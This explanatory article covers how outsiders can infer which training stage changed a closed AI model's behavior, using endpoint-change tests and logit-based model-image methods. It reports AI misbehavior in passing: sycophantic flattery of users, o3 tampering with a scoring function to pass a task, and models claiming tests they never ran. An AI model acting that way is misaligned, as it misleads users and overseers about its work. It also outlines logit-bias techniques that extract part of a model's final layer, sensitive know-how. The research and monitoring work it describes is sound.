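# Inferring training causes from black-box comparisons of dated AI model versions

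## Training stages, dated model versions and the causal question

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. A model that outsiders can reach only this way is called a closed model, and research that uses only its prompts and answers is called black-box research.

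Developers replace closed models often. A new version may write better code than its predecessor but also refuse fewer requests, or claim to have run a test it never ran. A trait is a tendency that appears across many prompts. Developers announce gains in ability, but they rarely say which part of training changed a trait. Outsiders want to know because the cause affects whether the trait is likely to last. A trait that comes from a reward may return in the next model trained on that reward, while one that comes from a hidden instruction can disappear suddenly.

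In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a model version dated March and a successor dated June. Users show both versions their poems and business plans, and the June version calls far more of them brilliant. The developer has not disclosed what changed between the two versions to cause the extra flattery.

### How a developer makes a model

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe a standard pipeline of at least three stages, to which some developers add others.

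In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text more readily than it answers questions. The model acquires facts, languages and the habits of people who write online at this stage, so new pretraining data could change the facts and opinions it reproduces and its default writing style. Some developers then add mid-training, a further run on a smaller, higher-quality mix of text.

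In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. Tone, length, layout and willingness to refuse requests are the traits most likely to change. If the examples for the June version open with a compliment, its responses probably will too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, mentions example responses written by "humans or existing models". A newer model could therefore pick up a trait from an older model's answers.

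Preference training uses judgments about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers use its scores to train the main model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model toward the judges' tastes, including any taste for warmth, confidence or agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In the formal model in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a single parameter sets how hard training pushes the main model toward high reward and away from its starting point, and a bias in the reward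 can grow as that pressure rises.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a result that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test. It could plausibly make a model more persistent, but it could also teach the model to game the check, since cheating that passes is rewarded too. OpenAI trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with large-scale reinforcement learning. Their system card includes a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 attempts at a task about making code run faster. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but METR's count does not show which training stage produced the behavior.

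Real pipelines don't separate these stages cleanly. OpenAI describes a single reinforcement learning step after supervised fine-tuning, with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, so one run can include both preference training and outcome-based training. The company also tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. An outsider comparing versions therefore sees the combined effect of several changes.

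A trait's name also doesn't reveal which training stage produced it. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, is usually attributed to preference training. But when Yang and colleagues measured it after each stage of three open models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. In one of those models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 percentage points in the last stage, which rewards checkable answers and has no obvious connection to flattery. Yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges at the preference stage. The two studies may be using the same word for different behaviors. Either way, if the invented June version flatters users, attributing that to human raters is a guess.

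### Weights, serving layer and version names

Each part of the serving layer can change the response to a prompt while the weights stay the same. These parts are the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may not see), the router that picks a model, the filters, the sampling settings, the hardware and the numerical precision.

Providers offer pinned snapshots, which have fixed identifiers and are presented as unchanging, and aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently chooses. The two can't always be told apart by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, *claude-sonnet-4-5* is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas *claude-sonnet-4-6*, which also lacks a date, is itself a pinned snapshot. Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", and it swaps the model behind a "latest" alias with each new release,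 after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *chat-latest* follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to it on August 6 and October 7. Two tests of *chat-latest* a few months apart may therefore compare different models, and a researcher who did not know this could mistake a planned replacement for drift.

A pinned model name doesn't fix everything that affects behavior, even when the provider keeps its word, and providers have not always done so. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that such updates occasionally produce small differences in behavior. In February 2026, OpenAI rebuilt part of the software that runs GPT-5.2, making it about 40% faster, and said the weights had not changed. In September, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6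 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A researcher who had compared the two models' image answers with an older version's before the fix would have measured the bug's effects along with those of training.

An API user chooses the endpoint (the address and model name that receive the request) and writes the prompt and, usually, some standing instructions. Many models also let the user set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and some return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Log-probabilities help in comparing versions because they can reveal a small shift that would take hundreds of sampled answers to detect. However, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log-probabilities.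 The developer keeps the training data, the rewards and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved between training stages) private.

### What it means for a stage to cause a change

A training stage caused a change in a trait if the trait would have stayed the same had the developer left that stage unchanged but still altered the others as it did. In the invented case, preference training caused the flattery if a third version, with March's preference training and June's pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and outcome-based training, would flatter no more than the March version.

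The third version normally does not exist. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty using potential outcomes, a statistical framework for cause and effect. The effect of a treatment is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it, written Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe only one of the two in a finished model. The paper treats an entire training stage as the treatment and asks how the final model would behave if that stage's updates had never happened. Comparing versions requires a different contrast, between the old recipe and the new one, because the March version also went through preference training.

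Write B for the share of answers that flatter, and let it depend on the recipes for pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and outcome-based training, in that order, with 0 for March's recipe and 1 for June's. The outsider can measure the total change:

B(1,1,1,1) − B(0,0,0,0)

The effect of the new preference training is a different quantity:

B(1,1,1,1) − B(1,1,0,1)

Suppose the March version flatters in 20% of answers and the June version in 35%. If the missing version, June without the new preference training, would have flattered in 21%, then preference training accounts for 14 of the 15 points of change. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call a difference in a chosen metric a behavioral shift only when it exceeds a threshold suited to the metric and its use. With a threshold of five points, the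 one-point difference between March and the missing version is not a shift, but the 14-point difference due to preference training is.

A training stage "left as it was" keeps the same recipe, meaning the data, rewards and settings, but its effect on the weights can't be held fixed when the base model changes. In reinforcement learning, the developer's reward signals score responses that the model itself writes. June's base model would write different responses from March's, so the March recipe would change its weights differently.

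The definition works poorly when stages interact. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have made the model sycophantic "when combined". Suppose that new example responses and a new reward together raise June's flattery by 15 points, but neither raises it alone. Undoing either one removes the whole rise, so both stages count as causes and their effects add up to 30 points, twice the actual rise. Now suppose that either change alone would have produced the full rise. Undoing one then makes no difference, so by the definition neither stage caused anything. In both cases, it is more useful to attribute the rise to the two changes together.

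Zhang and colleagues estimate a training stage's effect without retraining by adding up the approximate effects of its individual update steps. This makes the calculation feasible, but the sum can miss effects that arise only when steps act together. The method also requires the record of the training run, which is not available through an API.

### Five questions in order

Evidence about a trait change has to answer five questions, and each answer depends on the ones before it.

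1. Did anything change? Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one gushing reply proves little. A matched-prompt comparison gives both versions the same prompts under the same settings and compares the rates of a chosen trait. For the invented case, an answer would be that on 1,000 requests for feedback the March version flattered in 20% of its replies and the June version in 35%, with a sampling error on the gap of about four points either way.

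2. What changed? "Flattery" may be too broad a label. In all three models that Yang and colleagues studied, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning gave up correct answers under pushback less often than the base model did, and agreed with users' opinions more often. A single sycophancy score would have averaged a fall with a rise. A good answer for the June version is narrower: it praises users' own work more, but it corrects their factual errors as often as before.

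3. Did the weights change in a way that accounts for it? Two dated versions presumably have different weights, but the flattery could still come from a new system prompt or filter. One check is to run the March snapshot again in June. If it still flatters in 20% of replies, and the gap persists when both versions receive the same instructions, the weights become the likelier source; a hidden setting that applies only to the June version remains possible. The place of the remedy does not settle the matter. In the GPT-4o case OpenAI first reduced the flattery through the system prompt and only then restored the earlier version, although its own explanation pointed largely to training.

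4. Which stage did it? Here the answer has the form of the definition: with March's preference training and every other June alteration in place, flattery would have stood at 21%. Ciaperoni and colleagues add that the shift must be specific to the alteration, and they propose placebo controls to separate it from the drift that further training can bring anyway. A developer could train the missing version. An outsider has two finished versions, which do not by themselves determine the stage. Developers do not always know either. On a test of facts about people, OpenAI found a hallucination rate of 33% for o3 against 16% for its predecessor o1, noted that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and wrote that the cause needed more research.

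5. Which data or reward did it? "Preference training" still covers a great many suspects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a screen in which a language model judged 3,602 human values by how likely each was to make a model more sycophantic if a reward gave it too much weight; 2,072 passed on to practical tests. For the June version, a full answer might be that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings raised the flattery, and that without this reward the rate would have been 22%. The training method can matter as well as the material. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, an OLMo 3 model that merely imitated the preferred responses showed less than half of the rise in sycophancy that DPO had produced from the full pairs.

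## Checking that an endpoint serves the version it names

Rerunning the March snapshot in June is a useful check only if its name still points to the same model. Outsiders can judge this by reading what the provider promises and testing the endpoint's output for signs of change.

### What providers promise

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, which is to keep the weights and configuration behind an identifier fixed and to release any updated version under a new identifier. In 2025, it also wrote that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms, including Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic tells customers that if a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, the most likely cause is an update to its serving infrastructure. Customers can't inspect the weights, so they have to take these statements on trust.

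OpenAI's clearest statement came from Ted Sanders, a research manager there, after the company cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025. The cut raised the question of whether OpenAI had quantized the model, meaning stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save money. In a comment that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, Sanders answered that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name. Silent changes would annoy customers, he wrote, "so we never do this". He named *chatgpt-4o-latest* as an exception. His statement covers only the model, so OpenAI could still change the software around it.

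A date in a model's name does not always fix the model. In May 2025, Google began sending requests for *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25*, a preview version dated March 25, to the version dated May 6. Developers protested in a thread on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. They accepted that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice, but argued that a dated name implies a fixed snapshot. Other participants replied that nobody should have expected a preview to be stable. One developer found the redirect in the API's response, where the *model_version* field listed the May model although his application had requested the March one.

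Google formally responded eight days later, according to an update in the thread's title. It later redirected the May version as well. In a second thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer complained that the May version's style and accuracy had declined, and a reply confirmed that requests for that version now went to *gemini-2.5-pro*.

A redirect is worse than a shutdown for anyone comparing versions, because a shutdown at least produces an error. A researcher who ran the March and May previews side by side after the May 2025 redirect would have compared the May model with itself and concluded that nothing had changed. Google Cloud says that requests for a retired model on its platform typically return an error, but the Gemini API does not always return one. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which summarizes companies' announcements, reports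 that Google scheduled automatic routing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash requests to newer models from December 1, 2026. Saving the model name returned with each response takes little effort and would have exposed the May redirect.

### Retirement dates

Even when a provider keeps its promise, researchers can no longer run the comparison once the provider retires the older model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It scheduled the dated snapshots of GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on December 11, 2026, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It announced the January shutdowns on October 14, which gave users three months' notice rather than six.

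Snapshots can be publicly available for only a short time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name, and gives November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and acknowledges that researchers then lose access to it for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

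These dates apply only to Anthropic's own platforms. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, so a snapshot may remain available there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. Google's two platforms can also list different shutdown information for Google's own models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user pointed out that one platform listed no shutdown date for that model while the other listed October 20, 2026.

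Once a model version is retired, researchers usually can't send it new requests. Suppose the developer in the invented case withdraws the March version in September. Researchers can still use the saved answers to the original 1,000 requests, but if they later want to test whether the March version also flattered people about their health plans, they will have no public endpoint to use. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most outsiders will have only the answers they collected beforehand.

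### Changes in behavior without new training

Bugs in the serving layer can look like a worse model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 postmortem on infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

A fault that affects only some requests can explain only a limited change in the overall rate of a behavior. Suppose the June version's weights produce flattery in 20% of answers, the same rate as the March version's, and a bug affects 16% of requests. Even if every affected answer contained flattery, the overall rate would reach only about 33% (0.84 × 20% + 16%), so the bug alone could not produce the 35% that users measured.

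A new system prompt has no such ceiling, because it can affect every request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A user who saw Grok's opinions change overnight might well have suspected new training data. If the chatbot has changed but the API model still behaves as before, the cause is probably the prompt or another part of the product.

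### Tests on whole answers

Statistical tests for a changed endpoint compare a sample of its output collected at the start with one collected later, to determine whether the two differ by more than an unchanged endpoint's answers would by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It works as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts, 25 in the main experiments, and collect about ten answers to each from both endpoints at the same temperature.
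2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This count is the similarity score. Repeat for all such pairs, both within each sample and across the two.
3. Add the average similarity within the first sample to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average across the samples.
4. Pool all the answers, deal them at random into two new groups and compute the same quantity again. Repeat many times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the endpoints differ.

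With A and A′ standing for two answers from the first sample, and B and B′ for two from the second, step 3 is:

MMD = average(A, A′) + average(B, B′) − 2 × average(A, B)

If answers agree at 20 of 50 positions within each sample but at only 14 across the samples, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If they agree at 20 positions both within and across the samples, the result is 0.

Counting matching positions is crude, and two different models could in principle score 0. Counting only identical answers is stricter but does worse in small samples, because two long answers are rarely identical.

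Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves. They quantized some and watermarked others, which means adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. With 250 answers from each side of the comparison and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. One model was fine-tuned only on code, yet its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for the test to detect. The prompts that reveal a change are therefore weak evidence about the data that produced it.

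Many APIs return only text, so the researcher has to compare characters instead of tokens, which weakens the test. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the test's power to detect one mild form of quantization fell to 7%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Its power to detect a harsher form was still 100%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. They compared each with Meta's published weights, run at two common levels of precision, and flagged the 11 that differed from both. The search company Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit of an endpoint on one set of prompts cost a dollar or less.

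Closed models have no published weights to use as a reference, so a researcher can compare an endpoint only with its own earlier answers. This comparison can show that the endpoint has changed since the first sample, but not whether the first sample came from the model the endpoint named.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for continuous monitoring. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint every few hours, using 800 requests of a few tokens each per round. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers treated as the coordinates of a point. The full set of points is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system measures the distance between the two sets of points for each prompt, allowing for the spread within each set, and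 adds up the results. As before, shuffling the answers shows how large the total would be by chance.

If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is repeated every few hours, about one check in 20 would raise an alarm on an endpoint that never changed. Stability Monitor avoids this by adding up evidence over successive fingerprints and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. It then uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

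In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues swapped the model family, the model version, the serving software and the numerical precision on an endpoint they ran themselves. Stability Monitor detected each of these changes at the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Most of the changes tested were large, so the results don't show whether Stability Monitor would detect light fine-tuning.

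On real endpoints, the system found wide differences between companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the endpoint run by DeepInfra, a hosting company, triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. An endpoint that changes at every check is a poor baseline for measuring a trait, whatever the reason.

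### Tests on a single token

Where an API returns log-probabilities, one token of output is enough to test for a change.

In log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, between 5 and 20 depending on the provider. Identical requests return slightly different values, because servers process requests in batches whose composition varies and may send them to different chips. The method therefore repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of means:

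S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If a token's mean moves from −1.20 to −1.35, it contributes 0.15. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large S would be by chance.

To measure sensitivity, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange, which contains 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes that range from barely perceptible to severe. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than a fresh sample of the original. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that made much smaller changes to the weights, was hard for all the methods to detect. At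 GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with log-probabilities and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

The team then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. The other three included one to Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself, which is consistent with Sanders's statement.

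The monitoring could support a claim that OpenAI made no large changes to those endpoints, but not that it made no changes at all. The team had no record of the true changes to check against, so it set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, requiring S to exceed 1.0 and lie at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A single step of fine-tuning might not have passed that threshold.

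The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheapest form of the test there. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

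A method called B3IT, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced in 2026, recovers much of the same sensitivity from ordinary output. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a score. If d is the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens and T is the temperature, the probability of picking the first of them is:

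p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

When the gap is zero, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights then opens a gap of 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 51%, a difference that would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises above 99%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes easy to detect if at least two tokens tie for first place, and nearly impossible to detect if one token leads.

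To find border inputs, the researcher sends many very short prompts three times each, at temperature zero if the API allows it, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and noise in servers' calculations make exact ties between answers fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The researcher samples each border input 50 times to record its normal behavior. A later check takes three samples from each of five border inputs and looks for ones that now give only one answer. An unchanged border input with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. Five such inputs will all do so in only about one check in 1,000.

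On an expanded version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to run at temperature zero, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 real endpoints they tested. The survey covered only endpoints with an average price of at most 50 cents per million tokens, a tenth of o3's price after its cut. They also checked an earlier set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

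Few of the newest closed models allow this test in its published form. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward return an error if the user sets a temperature other than the default, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either. Hidden reasoning can also prevent the test. The team could not use B3IT on two endpoints that served OpenAI's open reasoning models because the API hid the reasoning, including the first token the model generated. GPT-6 Astra also does not provide log-probabilities, so an outsider has to use whole answers, which requires larger samples and is less sensitive.

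### Why a detected change does not show new training

All these tests detect a change in output, which many things other than training can cause. Chauvin and colleagues state that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish an infrastructure change from a model update. They argue that users need to know about either, which is reasonable for a customer whose application has stopped working. But someone trying to trace a trait to a training stage needs to know which of the two occurred.

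The confirmed cases had varied causes, none of which was further training of the model the endpoint named. When Stability Monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In another case, Together AI had replaced one model with another. Log-probability tracking also flagged an endpoint where the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

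A more sensitive test doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning can also detect small changes in hardware or serving software, which providers make for ordinary reasons. Asking the provider may not help either. The team that developed log-probability tracking contacted several companies about suspected changes in mid-2025. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

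A researcher can narrow the possible causes of a change by checking the changelog and the model name in the API's responses, which may reveal a redirect. If another cloud provider offers the same snapshot, the researcher can run the test there too. A change that appears on only one platform points to that platform's serving layer. A change that appears on all of them at once is harder to interpret, since it could come from new weights or from a software update that the developer sent to every host.

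A positive result also doesn't show whether the trait has changed, because an endpoint can change enough to trigger an alarm and still flatter users as often as before.

When a researcher compares two dated versions, these tests are most useful for checking whether the older one has changed. If the March endpoint shows no change between March and June, the researcher has better grounds for using fresh answers from it as a baseline. A test that finds the March and June versions different adds little, because they presumably have different weights.

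A test can find no difference even when something has changed. Tests on the first token can miss a setting that only makes answers shorter. A bug that affects 16% of requests would affect only two or three of the 15 samples in a typical B3IT check, and could easily go unnoticed. A filter that acts only on requests for feedback would leave the answer to "x" unchanged. The researcher therefore needs to resend the original feedback requests to the March endpoint as well as run a general test.

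## Technical clues to which part of a model was updated

If the weights changed between the March and June versions, the next question is whether both versions started from the same base model. If they did, new pretraining can't have made the June version flatter people, which leaves only the later training stages as possible causes. If the developer pretrained a new base model, any stage could be the cause, because the developer must also have repeated the later stages on the new weights.

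### The model image

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, look for the answer in the probabilities that a model gives to tokens. Before choosing each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token:

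logits = Wh

The model's width, d, is much smaller than its vocabulary size, v. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, only 4,096 numbers determine the 100,000 scores in each output. All the model's outputs therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional output space. Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the model's image.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens ("yes", "no" and "maybe"), a width of one, and W = (1, 2, −3). A prompt that produces h = 1 gives the logits (1, 2, −3), and one that produces h = 2 gives (2, 4, −6). Every output lies on one line through the origin, so no prompt could make this model produce the logits (1, 2, −1).

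If the developer adds a hidden system prompt and h rises from 1 to 2 for the same question, the logits change but stay on the line. They also stay on the line if the developer trains only the layers before W. But if training changes W to (1, 2.1, −3.1), the line tilts and meets the old one only at the origin.

APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, and the conversion loses any constant added to all the logits. The researcher therefore subtracts the average from each set of log-probabilities before comparing them, and the d-dimensional limit still holds for the resulting values.

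### What a changed image means

Finlayson and colleagues link the possible results to different kinds of update:

| Logits | Image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tune |

An unchanged image would be the most useful finding. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to have the same image unless someone designed them to, so a match between the March and June versions would be strong evidence that they share a base. It would also mean that no training stage had altered W, so any difference in behavior would have to come from the serving layer or from training confined to earlier layers.

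The low-rank row is a proposal that the study did not test. LoRA changes a matrix W to W + AB, where A and B are much thinner matrices and AB has a small rank r. In exact arithmetic, the old and new images would then share at least d − r dimensions, where d is the model's width. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is at least 4,080. Finlayson and colleagues suggest searching for this overlap in outputs collected before and after an update, but they left an efficient algorithm to future work. The search would also miss a LoRA update that left W unchanged, which would fall in the row above.

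Most pairs of dated versions will probably fall in the last row, which is the least informative. "Full fine-tune" covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and outcome-based reinforcement learning, since each can change every weight, including those in W. A newly pretrained base would also change the image. So if June's image differs from March's, the researcher learns that the final matrix changed, but not which training stage changed it.

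The image can also distinguish between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. Finlayson and colleagues took one output from a small open model, Pythia-70M, partway through pretraining and tried to reconstruct it from the outputs of different checkpoints. This worked only with outputs from the checkpoint that produced it, not with those from the checkpoints saved just before and after.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found the same sensitivity in a related test that uses only the order in which a model ranks its tokens. They took 100 rankings from another Pythia-70M checkpoint and checked whether other versions of W could produce them. After a single training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the full rankings was possible. Lowering the numerical precision of the weights had the same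 effect, so a provider's quantization of a model could be mistaken for new training.

Finlayson and colleagues' results do suggest a way to measure how far apart two models are. For each ranking of tokens by one model, they counted how many of the top tokens they had to include before the other model could not have produced that order. The number was higher for a later checkpoint of the same model than for a model trained from scratch on similar data, and it was below 100 for random weights. Two versions that share a base might therefore be measurably closer than two models pretrained separately. But the test requires one model's final matrix, and the researchers set no threshold for identifying a shared base. They needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish the open model Olmo 3 8B from its post-trained Instruct version, while APIs that return log-probabilities typically list no more than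 20.

### Measuring a closed model

No major API returns a score for every token. Where an API gives the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, a researcher can reach the rest through logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's score. The researcher adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the top five, and compares it with a reference token R, normally the model's first choice:

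score(i) − score(R) = log-probability(i) − log-probability(R) − B

Suppose B is 20 and the API returns −0.1 for the boosted token and −5.1 for the reference. The boosted token's true score is then 15 below the reference's. The researcher can recover one full output in about 25,000 requests by boosting four tokens at a time. An image requires d full outputs.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding the image of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning the subspace its outputs lie in, would cost $512. They raised the estimate to $2,724 because OpenAI's servers return slightly different values for identical requests. Once the researcher has saved the March image, they need only one full output from June to check whether that output lies in the same subspace.

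The outputs also reveal the model's width, d. Each new output adds a dimension until there are d of them, and every later output is a combination of earlier ones. The researcher can find d by computing the outputs' singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes and fall almost to zero after the dth. On Pythia models with known widths between 512 and 1,024, the drop came exactly at the model's width. A different width in the June version would be good evidence of a new base model, because ordinary fine-tuning does not resize a model's matrices.

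In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-0125*. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but they concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. About 504 corrupted outputs would raise it from 4,096 to 4,600.

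This explanation is plausible, but the measurement doesn't show that there were 504 bad outputs, and the rule about powers of two has exceptions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used a very similar method to measure another OpenAI model, *babbage-002*, at 1,536, which is not a power of two, and OpenAI confirmed the figure. They also measured two other versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed those results but asked the team not to publish them, so the public still can't check the 4,096. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists 4,650 as an upper limit.

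Matching widths are weak evidence that two models share a base. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B are both 4,096 wide, though they come from different developers. The measured width can also differ from the designed one. GPT-2 Small was built with a width of 768 but measures 757 because it does not use all of its dimensions. Carlini and colleagues also showed how a provider could make the same model appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding directions filled with noise.

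### Which APIs still return the necessary outputs

The cheap version of this method needs log-probabilities and logit bias on the same model. The estimated cost of an image rises from $512 to more than $16,000 without log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. Providers have a reason to restrict both, because the same requests let an attacker copy part of the model's final layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

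In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. This may slightly understate what was available, because Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities from xAI's Grok 4 that year.

OpenAI still documents both settings, but its *Create chat completion* page warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token. Asking for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the other three, though one user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20. The original GPT-5 models refused all such requests. The users did not report testing logit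 bias, so their results don't show that anyone could recover a full output from these models.

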